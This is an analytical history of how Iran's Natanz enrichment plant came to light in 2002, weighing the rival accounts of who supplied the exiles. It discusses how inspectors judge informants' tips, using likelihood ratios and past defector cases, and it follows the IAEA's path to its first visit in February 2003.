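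That argument would fit any government that was watching Iran's purchases, and there are reasons to doubt that the American government was the source. American officials would have been giving secrets to a group on their own government's terrorist list, soon after taking the same matter to the IAEA through official channels. The Bush administration also does not seem to have wanted a public confrontation with Iran at the time. Albright remembers that the most anyone could get from the administration in late 2002 was a remark to the effect that it would deal with Tehran after Baghdad. An individual official might have disagreed with that policy. Porter says that neoconservatives in the Pentagon liked the MEK and wanted to use it to destabilise Iran, though he dates those proposals to 2003 and 2004. Lewis cites no witness to a leak by an American. This is the weakest of the three accounts of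 who told the exiles, although its first half, on what Washington knew and told the IAEA, is supported by the best evidence in the dispute.

### The case for Israel

More people, on different sides of the debate, have pointed to Israel. Porter's 2008 article quotes an interview that Connie Bruck of *The New Yorker* published in 2006. In *Training Terrorists in Nevada*, an April 2012 Democracy Now! interview, Hersh described what he had heard himself and what ElBaradei had told him. Porter's *Guess who credits the Mossad with producing the 'laptop documents?'*, in Middle East Eye, discusses a popular history of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, by Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal.

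| Witness | Claim | How the witness would know | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahriar Ahy, adviser to the monarchist leader Reza Pahlavi, in 2006 | "A friendly government" gave the information to several opposition groups | Perhaps first-hand, if his own side received it | Belonged to a camp that competed with the MEK |
| Israeli intelligence officials, in late 2006 | Israel knew of Natanz a year before the press conference | Probably first-hand | Credit for their service |
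| Bar-Zohar and Mishal, in 2010 | A Mossad officer found Natanz, and the CIA seemed to think the Mossad and Britain's MI6 were feeding the MEK | Unnamed sources | Their book celebrates the Mossad |
| Bergman, in January 2012 | After Israel decided not to bomb Natanz, information about it "was leaked" to the exiles | Does not say | Relied on Israeli officials for his reporting |
| ElBaradei, as Hersh reported in April 2012 | He had heard that Israel was behind the information | Hearsay | Often at odds with Washington over Iran, but no clear stake in this question |

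Ahy is the most interesting of them because he may have received the information himself. He told Bruck that it had not come from the MEK and that a government had given it to "more than one opposition group". When she asked whether he meant Israel, he smiled and explained why a government might not want to be the public source, but he never said yes. As a monarchist, he had a strong motive to deny the MEK credit for its greatest success. But his story is specific and would be risky to invent, since people in other exile groups could contradict it.

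Porter reads more into the Israeli officials' statement than they said. He quotes them as claiming that they knew about Natanz early and kept it from the public to protect their sources, and he presents this as evidence that the MEK got its data from the Mossad. The claim is consistent with that account, because a service worried about its sources might well prefer that someone else disclose the site. But the officials do not say in the quotation that Israel told the exiles anything.

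Bergman went further, writing that some in Israel's military and intelligence establishment had wanted to bomb Natanz at once, that Prime Minister Ariel Sharon did not authorise it, and that the information was leaked to the exiles instead. Foreign Policy's *What's new in the latest speculation over Israel attacking Iran* (2012) noted at the time that he was reporting as fact what had generally been speculation. His sentence does not name the leaker, and the context only implies that it was Israel. He also wrote, wrongly, that the exiles had announced a "centrifuge installation". That error does not mean he was wrong about the leak, but it suggests that he was working from later retellings of the press conference and not from its text.

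Hersh remembered correctly that the exiles had not mentioned enrichment. He said that someone had told him "at the time" that Israel was behind the information, that he had raised this with ElBaradei, and that ElBaradei had heard the same thing. *The New Yorker*'s fact-checkers later got permission from ElBaradei's office to print it, which is good evidence that the conversation took place. It does not show where ElBaradei had heard it, and since Hersh brought the story up first, both men may have heard the same rumour.

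Bar-Zohar and Mishal add less than they seem to. Bergman accused Bar-Zohar of plagiarising his articles for much of the book, so the two Israeli accounts of Natanz may be a single account. Bar-Zohar's research assistant told Porter that he had "other sources" for most of the material on the MEK and Natanz but could not discuss them. Porter suspects that Bar-Zohar and Mishal cited the CIA's suspicions to get past Israel's military censors, who tend to be more lenient with foreign reports. If so, their roundabout wording conceals real knowledge, but a rumour would read the same way. By November 2011 The Christian Science Monitor was reporting that it was "widely believed" Israel had passed the evidence to the MEK, without giving any source for the belief.

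Bruck's reporting establishes that Israel and the MEK were in contact. She wrote that Israel had had a relationship with the group since the late 1990s and had helped it beam broadcasts from Paris into Iran, and an Israeli diplomat confirmed to her that Israel had found it "useful". Information can pass both ways in such a relationship. An MEK contact might have reported strange building work near Kashan to the Israelis, and they might have worked out what it was and later encouraged the group to publish. If so, the NCRI and the Israelis would both be telling the truth about their part.

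Israel is the most likely of the three to have been the exiles' source. A government probably supplied at least the core of what they had on Natanz, and the MEK may have added local detail of its own. Israel's role is still some way from being established, because none of the people in the table said on the record that they had passed the material on, received it or watched anyone else do so.

### Records that would settle it

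The American briefing would be the easiest part to prove. The IAEA should have a note of the meeting. Hibbs also reported that the Agency assigned a few staff to study commercial satellite photographs of the two sites, which somebody must have ordered. An invoice for pictures of Natanz dated before 14 August 2002 would show, without relying on an official's memory, that the Agency knew where to look before the exiles spoke, though it would not show who had told the exiles.

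American intelligence reports from 2001 and 2002 would show when the name Natanz first appeared and what kind of source supplied it. They might also identify that source as Israel or the MEK. Lewis joked in 2006 that his readers' grandchildren would find out once the files were declassified. If Bergman is right that Sharon made a decision, Israeli files on it would presumably record what the government chose to do instead of bombing.

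The NCRI could strengthen its case by giving its informants' original reports, with names removed, to someone who could check when they were written. A 2001 report describing the site in a local person's words would be hard to dismiss.

The most practical test may be to check Ahy's story with other exiles. If a friendly government did offer the material to several opposition groups, monarchists and others may still have copies or remember it, and they have no secrets law to obey and no wish to protect the MEK. A 2002 document in a rival group's papers would come close to proving an outside supplier if it predated the press conference and had the same company names in the same odd spellings as Jafarzadeh's.

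### Speaking through exiles, and the inspectors' problem

Ahy told Bruck that a government might pass information through an exile group because, if it gave the information to the United States openly, "it would be received differently. Better to come from an opposition group." Many governments would have immediately discounted an Israeli accusation against Iran. An exile group was hardly neutral, but it could present itself as Iranians reporting on their own country.

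Passing information through the exiles could also help an intelligence service protect its real source, because Iran's security officers would start by looking for a traitor with links to the MEK. If the information turned out to be wrong, the exiles would take the blame. Once the information was public, diplomats, journalists and inspectors could discuss it without revealing any intelligence. The exiles would get publicity and a reputation for being well informed.

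All this makes verification harder, because the verifying body sees an accusation without seeing where it came from. In August 2002 the IAEA had coordinates from the United States and could read a speech by an exile group that named the same two places. If Israel had told both the Americans and the exiles, what might have looked like two agreeing sources was only one. The Agency also could not question whoever had seen the site or find out what a go-between had left out. Under the NCRI's account, a follow-up question about the purpose of the halls might eventually have reached someone who worked there, whereas under the Israeli account it would have reached a press office that knew only what it had been given.

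Informants can also get credit for information that wasn't theirs. Porter writes that American officials treated the MEK as a credible source on Iran's nuclear programme after 2002 mainly because it had identified Natanz, and that the CIA then passed the group's claims to the IAEA for five years without saying where they came from. If the Israeli story is also true, the Natanz information had reached the IAEA under the MEK's name but came from a government, so the IAEA could have learned nothing from it about how good the MEK's own informants were.

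The source of the "laptop documents" is also disputed. These were about 1,000 pages that the United States obtained in 2004 and presented as evidence of Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. Karsten Voigt, a German foreign ministry official, said that "an Iranian dissident group" had supplied them, and a second German official told Porter that the group was the NCRI. Unnamed American intelligence officials told *The New York Times* that no resistance group had been involved. Porter believes that the Mossad forged the documents. According to Linzer, CIA analysts considered whether Israel had fabricated them but dropped the idea. ElBaradei wrote in his memoirs that "no one knew if any of this was real", but the IAEA still had to ask Iran to explain the contents. Iran replied that the documents were forgeries supplied by the MEK and demanded copies to analyse, which the United States refused to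 hand over.

Even a single government can lose track of where a claim came from. In the speech where he denied being surprised over Iran, Tenet admitted that analysts had missed a warning about an unreliable source on Iraq. The Los Angeles Times reported an intelligence official's later explanation that an Iraqi exile group had delivered the man to the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which first circulated his stories about mobile germ-weapons laboratories and later warned that he might be making them up. The stories still appeared in Powell's presentation to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Those analysts had access to the warning, but the IAEA has no right to see a government's notes on its informants, so its inspectors may never see such a warning.

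## Deciding how much weight an informant deserves

An inspectorate that cannot find out where a tip came from still has to decide how far to believe it. It can ask how much likelier it would be to receive the report if the claim were true than if it were false. This question is more useful than asking whether the informant is honest, because honest people make mistakes and liars sometimes pass on things that are true. Statisticians call the answer to it a likelihood ratio. A ratio of ten should multiply the inspectorate's odds that the claim is true by ten, while a ratio of one should leave them unchanged, however alarming the report. An informant's access, motive, detail, past record and independence from other sources all matter because they change this ratio.

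### What makes a tip stronger or weaker

An informant may have direct knowledge of only some of what he reports. In 1991 an Iraqi electrical engineer fled his country and told American officials about a secret programme to enrich uranium. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* (Albright and Hibbs, 1991) reports that officials thought much of his account credible because he knew many of the sites. The press also reported him as saying that Iraq had already made 40 kg of highly enriched uranium. One official said that the engineer had "no first-hand knowledge" of that, and compared him to a car worker who fits a single component and then tells people how fast the car can go. UN inspectors later estimated that Iraq could have made at most 3 kg.

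Nearly every informant wants something, such as revenge, money, asylum or a change of government, so a motive does not show that a claim is false. A motive weakens a report by making it more likely that the informant would have made the same claim even if it were false. The MEK would have accused Iran of wanting a bomb whether or not Iran wanted one, so that part of its August 2002 speech gave governments very little information. The same motive gave the MEK no particular reason to name Natanz, where a single visit could have proved it wrong.

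Informants are most tempted to fabricate when they are rewarded before anyone has checked their story. An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball told tales of mobile germ-weapons laboratories that helped make the case for the 2003 war. He was more forthcoming while he needed help with resettlement than after he had received it. A CIA officer pointed this out in December 2002 and suspected him of embellishing. The suspicion was reasonable, but a truthful refugee might also lose interest in interviews once he had the help he needed.

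Detail helps only if a liar would have trouble supplying it. CIA analysts believed Curveball partly because his descriptions were technical and American contractors found that the design he described would work. But a chemical engineer can describe a workable plant without having seen one. The officer who doubted him argued that the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to certain places, not what went on there. Iraqi exiles' prewar claims were as "detailed and specific" as the MEK's, according to *New Allegations Against Iran* (Prasad and Cirincione, 2004), and none of them proved true.

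Small details that an outsider would get wrong are a better test. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Two weeks later he met the IAEA and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which were both inspecting Iraq. UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995) records that the inspectors showed him a document they had received by fax that April, supposedly a letter to him about the nuclear programme. He said that it was false and that even its first phrase was wrong. The IAEA had already concluded that it was false. In 2003 the IAEA caught another forgery in much the same way. Papers about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

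A good record also makes an informant's claims more credible, provided that someone has checked the earlier ones. The MEK's record was mixed after 2002. It had been right about Natanz and Arak, but when it announced in November 2004 that Iran had received highly enriched uranium from A. Q. Khan and was enriching more at a hidden site in Tehran, it offered nothing that outsiders could confirm without an inspection.

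A record of an informant's unreliability helps only if it reaches the people who read his reports. In May 2002, the Pentagon's intelligence agency issued a warning about a man whom an Iraqi exile group had brought to it, but it neither withdrew his earlier report nor attached the warning to it. Analysts had to remember the warning and recognise which report it applied to. Within two months they were using his story again, which is how it got into Powell's UN speech. Inspectors can also give feedback to intelligence agencies. David Kay, who led IAEA teams in Iraq in 1991, explains in Kay and Sutterlin's *Interview with David Kay* (2000) that he told intelligence officers what his teams had found so that their information would be better the next time.

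Independence is the easiest of these qualities to overestimate. Two reports are independent only if the second could have differed from the first, and even a careful interviewer can undermine that by suggesting an answer. When Kamel said that Iraq had made "very few" missile warheads for biological weapons, the head of UNSCOM, Rolf Ekeus, asked "25?" and Kamel said yes. Kamel also agreed, when prompted, that a bombed enrichment site was called Tarmiya. The note-taker recorded the questions as well as the answers, so readers can see that neither reply is much of a confirmation. They could not have seen this from a summary saying only that Kamel "confirmed" 25 warheads.

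### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real tips. Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a particular site is hiding nuclear work. They then receive a tip that is ten times as likely if the site is hiding such work as if it is not. The tip multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 19, which is 10 chances in 29, or about 34%.

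Suppose there are 8,000 sites like this one, of which 400 hide nuclear work and 7,600 do not. If informants report half of the sites that hide nuclear work and one in twenty of the others, inspectors will receive 200 correct tips and 380 false ones. Although the informants are ten times more likely to report a site that hides nuclear work than one that does not, most of their tips are wrong because there are so many more sites without hidden work.

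Suppose a second informant, equally reliable and unconnected to the first, looks at the same 580 sites and reports 100 of the 200 guilty ones and 19 of the 380 innocent ones. A site reported by both informants then has about an 84% chance of being guilty (100 out of 119). But if the second informant only repeats the first, all 580 sites get a second report and the chance stays at 34%.

| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Odds that the site hides nuclear work | Chance |
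|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One tip, ten times likelier if the claim is true | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| The tip and a second report with the same origin | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| The tip and a second, independent report of equal strength | 100 to 19 | 84% |
| The tip and a satellite image twenty times likelier if the claim is true | 200 to 19 | 91% |

The satellite image is such strong evidence partly because its errors have different causes from the informant's. An analyst can misread a warehouse as a factory, but an exile with a grudge cannot make a building appear in the photograph. To justify the factor of twenty, the image would have to show something unusual at innocent sites, which a large excavation is not.

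Reports are often partly independent, in which case a second report adds some weight, but less than a fully independent one would. If, given the first report, the second is only twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the chance that the claim is true rises from 34% to 51%. The IAEA could not tell how independent the exiles' speech was, since it might have shared a source with the American briefing, so satellite images of Natanz were safer support.

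The starting figure matters as much as the tip. With the same tip, someone who began at 1% would end at 9%, and someone who began at 20% would end at 71%, so they could agree about everything the informant said and still disagree about whether to believe it. Experts on Iraq have started both too low and too high. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reported that before 1991 American analysts had dismissed an enrichment method as slow and inefficient when Iraq was in fact using it. By 2002 they had overcorrected and started from the assumption that Iraq was hiding something.

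High initial confidence in an informant can be corrected if analysts let contrary evidence lower it, but those working on Curveball's reports did not. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories used to enter and leave one site. The analysts discounted this by speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive them. When years of searching found no laboratories, they took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. Failing to find a laboratory should have counted at least a little against his story, because finding one would have counted in its favour.

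How an inspectorate should act on a 34% probability depends on how much harm a mistake would do. That probability is easily high enough to justify asking for a visit, but far too low to justify accusing a state of breaking a treaty.

### Four other informants on secret weapons

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. In 1986 he gave the London *Sunday Times* about 60 photographs from inside the centre and described an underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. American intelligence had believed for years that Israel had the bomb, but the newspaper's experts used his production figures to estimate an arsenal of 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed. The photographs were genuine, but the warhead figure was an inference, and later public estimates have mostly been lower, at around 90. Israeli agents lured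 Vanunu to Rome and abducted him before the story appeared. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. In *Societal Verification*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993) counted him among those punished for putting humanity above national law. His disclosures had little effect on policy. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no inspectors had the right to check his claims, and Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

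The Iraqi engineer who fled in 1991 revealed that Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate the two isotopes. The United States had given them up for weapons work after the Second World War. Particles on Western hostages freed in December 1990 had hinted at this inconclusively. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, write that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts had all overlooked the method. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the omens had "looked good" at the first inspection that May. The engineer was right about the programme and its main sites, though not, it seems, about how much it had produced. Davis and Kay say that his testimony made it "much easier to piece together a puzzle" involving two huge plants. Satellite photographs mattered at least as much. An analyst happened to recognise odd shapes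 he had seen at another site during the war, and in June inspectors chased and photographed a convoy carrying the equipment. Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes on 7 July, and the IAEA's Board condemned it eleven days later. The engineer stayed in American hands and was not named. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that they had wanted to keep the defection from Saddam, who might put his remaining nuclear scientists under close watch.

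Hussein Kamel told the inspectors in 1995 that Iraq was hiding blueprints, computer disks and two missile launchers, but he also said, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." UNSCOM already had evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, but it did not know the full extent of the germ-weapons programme. Kamel's defection had an effect even before he spoke to the inspectors. MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995) reported that Baghdad had dropped a deadline it had set for Ekeus and invited him to visit. Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents and admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. After the 2003 war, American investigators concluded that Iraq had indeed got rid of its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s. By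 then, advocates of the war had quoted Kamel on the concealment but left out what he said about the destruction, an omission criticised in Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003). Kamel had returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. Almost 100 of his reports reached the United States between January 2000 and September 2001, but the Germans would not let American officers question him. Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to back him up. One later recanted, and the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already labelled another a fabricator. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies nevertheless declared "high confidence"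 that Iraq had biological weapons, and Powell repeated Curveball's story in his UN speech weeks before the invasion. The story was false. Curveball had lost his job in 1995 and was not in Iraq during the supposed accident, and search teams found no mobile laboratories. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. He had long since obtained the right to stay in Germany. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the commission that investigated the failure judged that having no human sources was better than being "seduced by a human source who is telling lies".

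The method in the worked example shows how this could happen. If four independent sources each supplied a report ten times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false, a 5% chance would rise to 99.8%. The American assessment attributed its claim about the laboratories to multiple sources, which gave readers the impression of similarly strong support, but it depended almost entirely on one man. If his reports and those of the other sources were worthless, the chance should have stayed at 5%.

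Exile politics played a smaller part in the Curveball affair than many people assume, though Iraq is the obvious warning against trusting a group like the MEK. The exile group linked to the fabricator was the Iraqi National Congress (INC), which wanted Saddam overthrown. A senator, summing up an inquiry in the Congressional Record (2006), said that false information from the INC had helped support the invasion. But CIA investigators found no sign that the INC or anyone else had coached Curveball, and they judged that INC sources had made little difference to the intelligence estimates. Both views may be right, since a story can matter more in a politician's speech than in an analyst's estimate. Curveball seems to have wanted only asylum, so screening out informants with political aims would not have caught him.

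Vanunu and the engineer of 1991 were most reliable about the buildings and equipment they had worked with, and less reliable about how much those had produced. Someone who works in one part of a plant rarely sees its production records. It also made a large difference whether anyone could go to the site and check. Kay told the US Senate that without allied intelligence his inspectors "would not have been able to operate", as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq* reported. He also said in his later interview that a lot of what the intelligence services knew was "simply wrong", and that inspections had shown it. An inspectorate can listen to doubtful informants if it can check what they say.

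These famous cases are not a random sample, because people remember them for informants who were spectacularly right or disastrously wrong. Tips that led inspectors to nothing, tips that nobody opened, and informants whom the police caught before they could report have mostly left no public trace. Three good informants out of four therefore doesn't show that informants are right 75% of the time, and it is hard to say whether the true figure is higher or lower. An inspectorate could measure the reliability of its own informants by logging every tip when it arrives, including the dull ones, and later recording how each turned out.

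### Asking citizens to report

All of these informants acted on their own initiative, and no treaty protected them. Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, wanted to change that. In the early 1990s he was studying how the world could check a complete ban on nuclear weapons. He argued that technical methods that catch 90 to 95% of cheating are good enough for most weapons, but that a state that hid even a few nuclear bombs from a disarmed world could blackmail it. To help catch the rest, he proposed what he called societal verification. Its main part was citizen reporting. The treaty would give every citizen the right and duty to report violations to an international authority, and would require each government to write this into national law. Scientists would also watch their own profession for warning signs, such as a colleague who suddenly stops publishing or a laboratory that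 recruits more young engineers than its stated work needs.

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop, traces the idea of societal verification, which is older than the term, to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1961 Szilard suggested paying informants a million dollars tax-free. The accused government would have to provide the money and would get it back if the information proved false. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn also proposed rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Rotblat was wary of rewards because they might encourage false reports.

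He had some evidence that people would take part. In a 1958 poll in six countries, majorities everywhere favoured making it a duty to report secret attempts to build nuclear weapons, and at least half of those asked said they would do it themselves. Scientists and engineers were keener than everyone else, by 84% to 69%. However, they made up only about 1.5% of the sample, all six countries were democracies, and saying yes to a pollster is much easier than informing on an employer.

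The main objection is that dictatorships punish people who report on them. Rotblat answered it with the example of Saddam's Iraq. If such a state refused to join the treaty, he argued, other countries would take the refusal as a declaration that it wanted the bomb, and would respond with sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its soil, where citizens could make their reports. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

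The last point is a good one, since a single engineer made a great difference in 1991. The rest of the reply depends on a dictator who breaks a promise not to build bombs keeping a promise not to harm informants. A monitoring office in the capital might simply show the secret police whom to follow. Vanunu's case suggests that informants are at risk outside dictatorships too. Citizen reporting looks more promising for people who have already left, or who can get out with their families, so the asylum clause may be more useful than the duty to report. Transcend's *Protecting Whistleblowers* notes that the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty, includes a right of asylum for those who report violations. Dieter Deiseroth, a German judge, took up Rotblat's idea and pressed for legal protection for whistleblowers. Supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause" during the negotiation of the 2017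 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but the negotiating governments did not agree to it.

Fear also affects what an inspectorate can conclude from silence. Assuming for simplicity that nobody makes false reports, if half of all real violations would bring a report, hearing nothing about the site with a 5% chance of hiding nuclear work lowers that chance to about 2.6%. In a country where only one violation in twenty would bring a report, the chance falls only to about 4.8%. Silence from a frightened population is hardly evidence of compliance, and an inspectorate that treated it as reassurance would be most confident about the countries where fear keeps people from reporting.

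Later versions of the idea require less of citizens. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) dropped the plan of "tasking" them to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies". It proposed that governments and international bodies use what people already publish, such as commercial satellite images, social media posts and the work of outside experts. Corey Hinderstein, who had publicly identified Natanz as a centrifuge plant in 2002, chaired the group that wrote it. This approach is much safer for everyone involved, but satellite images rarely show what is happening inside a building, which an insider can report. Most of the outside experts also work in the United States and Western Europe. The Princeton report warns that they tend to look where their own governments are already looking, and to treat secrecy as a sign of guilt.

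Rotblat also worried about hoaxes, and about governments that might flood the system with false alarms to discredit it. He suggested ignoring anonymous reports, investigating informants before acting on what they said, and perhaps penalising lies. Penalties make sense if they apply only to proven lies. Ignoring anonymous reports would be a bad rule, because it would shut out the people with the most to fear. An unsigned letter deserves little belief by itself, but if it gives the address of a workshop, inspectors can check the address without knowing who wrote the letter.

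Asylum is harder to get right, because it is both what a genuine informant from a dictatorship needs and what Curveball apparently lied to get. Refusing it would deter honest informants as well as dishonest ones. A receiving country could reduce the temptation to lie by judging the danger an applicant faces separately from the value of the information, so that a more exciting story would not improve anyone's chance of staying.

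## From public allegation to first inspection

A tip that justifies a visit is of little use until the state lets inspectors in. ElBaradei first visited Natanz on 21 February 2003, 191 days after the exiles' press conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran*, the agreements then in force did not oblige Iran to admit the Agency to Natanz or Arak.

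### The first four months

The Agency began with work it could do without telling Iran. The United States had given it the coordinates of both sites, and according to a story by Mark Hibbs quoted by Arms Control Wonk, it assigned "a handful" of staff in Vienna to study commercial satellite photographs. ISIS wrote on 20 February 2003 that the IAEA had used commercial images and information from member states to determine during the autumn that Natanz was an enrichment plant. ISIS also wrote that the Agency had not known of the site until the exiles named it. This contradicts Hibbs's story, but ISIS may not have heard of the American briefing.

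Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, a vice-president of Iran and the head of its atomic energy organisation, came to Vienna in September for the General Conference, the annual meeting of IAEA member states. He told the conference that Iran planned nuclear power stations with a total capacity of 6,000 megawatts within two decades, and that this required planning ahead for the fuel cycle, the chain of plants that make reactor fuel and deal with it after use. ElBaradei met him during the conference and asked whether Iran was building the two plants that the media had reported in August. According to the IAEA, Aghazadeh gave some information about Iran's fuel-cycle plans and agreed that ElBaradei could visit both sites later that year with safeguards experts.

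Citing the media let ElBaradei ask about Natanz without revealing what the Americans had given him. He also asked in private, which spared Iran embarrassment but gave it little reason to hurry. The two sides set the visit for October, but Iran postponed it to December and then to February. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that Tehran had given no reason for the second delay, but according to the Associated Press, ElBaradei said Iranian officials had told him President Khatami would be away. Over the months ElBaradei also heard that Khatami was ill and that the dates were inconvenient, but none of these reasons explained why safeguards experts needed the president there to visit a building site.

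The Agency was also patient in public. On 12 December it said in a statement that Iran had informed it in September that "it was building new facilities" for a fuel cycle, and a spokeswoman told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, much the same. These statements were generous to Iran, because by the Agency's own account the following June, Aghazadeh had talked about intentions, and Iran did not declare the Natanz plants until February.

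The United States meanwhile kept to private channels. It briefed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in October on the suspected enrichment plant, according to the headline of Hibbs's story. Governments that license nuclear exports therefore knew of the suspicion about two months before the public did.

### Identifying Natanz from photographs

Albright and Hinderstein (2002), in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, describe how ISIS used the exiles' information to look for both sites and buy pictures of them. The directions were crude, and those for Natanz gave only a distance and bearing from the city of Kashan and some notes on the roads. ISIS searched the archive of DigitalGlobe, a company that sells satellite images, and found an image of Natanz taken on 16 September 2002.

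Albright told FDD in 2025 that ISIS had found Arak quickly but Natanz "took some work". Arak was probably easier to recognise. Corey Hinderstein said on television that the plant there looked very similar to heavy-water plants in countries such as Pakistan, and pointed to a Z-shaped structure. At Natanz, the most important buildings were still large holes in the ground.

ISIS used the exiles' location but rejected their description of the plant. In December it gave only a brief reason for thinking that Natanz was a centrifuge plant, "the nature of the buildings". Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, gave a much fuller analysis three weeks after ElBaradei's visit, using a second image from early February. By then they knew that it was a centrifuge plant, so the site's features may have looked like stronger evidence than they had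 in December. Most of those features also have other possible explanations.

| Visible in the images | Why it suggests a centrifuge plant | What else it could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Two underground halls, each about 190 by 170 metres | Room for tens of thousands of machines | Any large factory or store |
| Very thick walls, and a vehicle tunnel shaped to stop a direct bomb hit | The owner expects an air attack and thinks the contents worth protecting | A missile or munitions plant |
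| Six large surface buildings with no roof exits or exhausts, and skylights only at the entrances | Enclosed space for assembling and testing delicate machines | Other precision manufacturing |
| A security fence round the site and a further enclosure round the six buildings | Sensitive work | Most military sites |

The exiles' claim that the site was nuclear considerably narrowed what it could be. A reprocessing plant would normally have a tall chimney for radioactive gases, and a fuel fabrication plant would hardly need two buried halls of that size. Among nuclear plants, a centrifuge enrichment plant fits the pictures best. Without the exiles' claim or some other reason to think the site was nuclear, an analyst could not safely have ruled out a missile factory.

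The Arms Control Association noted that ISIS credited its finding on Arak to "photo interpretation", but its finding on Natanz to the images and unidentified "other sources". If those sources were American officials, or IAEA staff who had heard from them, ISIS was partly repeating the American assessment, and CNN's later confirmation from American officials would have added nothing new. The photographs did independently show that Iran was building something very large, guarded and partly buried close to where the exiles had said.

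Albright and Hinderstein roughly estimated the plant's capacity from its floor area. They assumed about one square metre for each centrifuge, and reckoned that the two halls, with about 60,000 square metres between them, could hold about 50,000 centrifuges. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). At up to 5 SWU a year per centrifuge, the plant could perform up to 250,000 SWU a year. Fuel for 6,000 megawatts of reactors would take about 600,000 SWU a year, so Natanz could have met at most about 42% of that demand.

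This was far more capacity than a weapons programme needs, and Albright and Hinderstein accepted that it supported Iran's civilian explanation. But they calculated that 10,000 SWU a year, or 4% of the total, could produce enough highly enriched uranium for three weapons a year. A country able to make 50,000 centrifuges could make a few thousand more for a second, secret plant. The size of the halls is therefore weak evidence of what Iran intended to do with them.

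The September image was also taken at a good time, when the walls of the halls and a road leading down to them were visible from above. By February, a smaller underground building beside the halls seemed to have a roof, and much of the road had disappeared underground. If the exiles had spoken a year later, analysts might have seen little more in new images than earth and a few surface buildings.

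### The December broadcast

CNN first showed the images on 12 December. Albright says ISIS went public because Iran kept telling the Agency "next month", which "just got ridiculous". That autumn he had also been trying to challenge the American claim that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, and had concluded that being right achieved little unless people heard about it.

The next day the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, said Iran had been "caught constructing a secret underground site where it could produce fissile material", meaning material for a bomb. In Iran Watch's *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program (Excerpts)* (2002), he also argues that a country rich in oil and gas had no economic reason to build such plants. He said the gas Iran burned off each year held more energy than the reactors it wanted would produce.

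The pictures alone could not establish Boucher's claim that Iran had probably never intended to declare Natanz as part of a peaceful programme. Burying a plant shows that its owner fears an air attack, but a state might fear one even if it meant to declare the plant. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 even though it was under IAEA safeguards. Boucher had stronger evidence for what he said about Iran's delays and its refusal of the IAEA's 1992 request for earlier reporting of new plants.

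Iran denied having a weapons programme but did not deny that the sites existed. Its ambassador to the United Nations, Javad Zarif, says in CNN's *Experts Believe Iran May Be Developing Nuclear Capabilities* (2002) that any nuclear site in the photographs would belong to the peaceful energy programme, but he did not say what either site was for. A government spokesman, quoted in the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003), said that Iran had no "hidden atomic activities". On 14 December the foreign minister, Kamal Kharrazi, promised to invite the IAEA to Natanz and Arak but gave no date.

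ElBaradei responded coolly, "This is not a surprise to us," and added that it was the Agency's job to verify whether the programme was peaceful. IAEA officials pointed out to CNN that nothing Iran was known to have done broke international law.

On 9 February, twelve days before ElBaradei reached Natanz, Khatami said on television that Iran was mining uranium and had prepared processing plants near Isfahan and Kashan. ISIS took this as an acknowledgement of Natanz. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Natanz Facility* (2003) reports that Iranian officials later explained their earlier silence by saying they had feared the United States would press foreign suppliers to stop helping. In doing so, they also admitted that Iran had foreign suppliers to protect. Their explanation is plausible, since Boucher had said in December that Washington would keep trying to block Iran's purchases.

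### Inside Natanz

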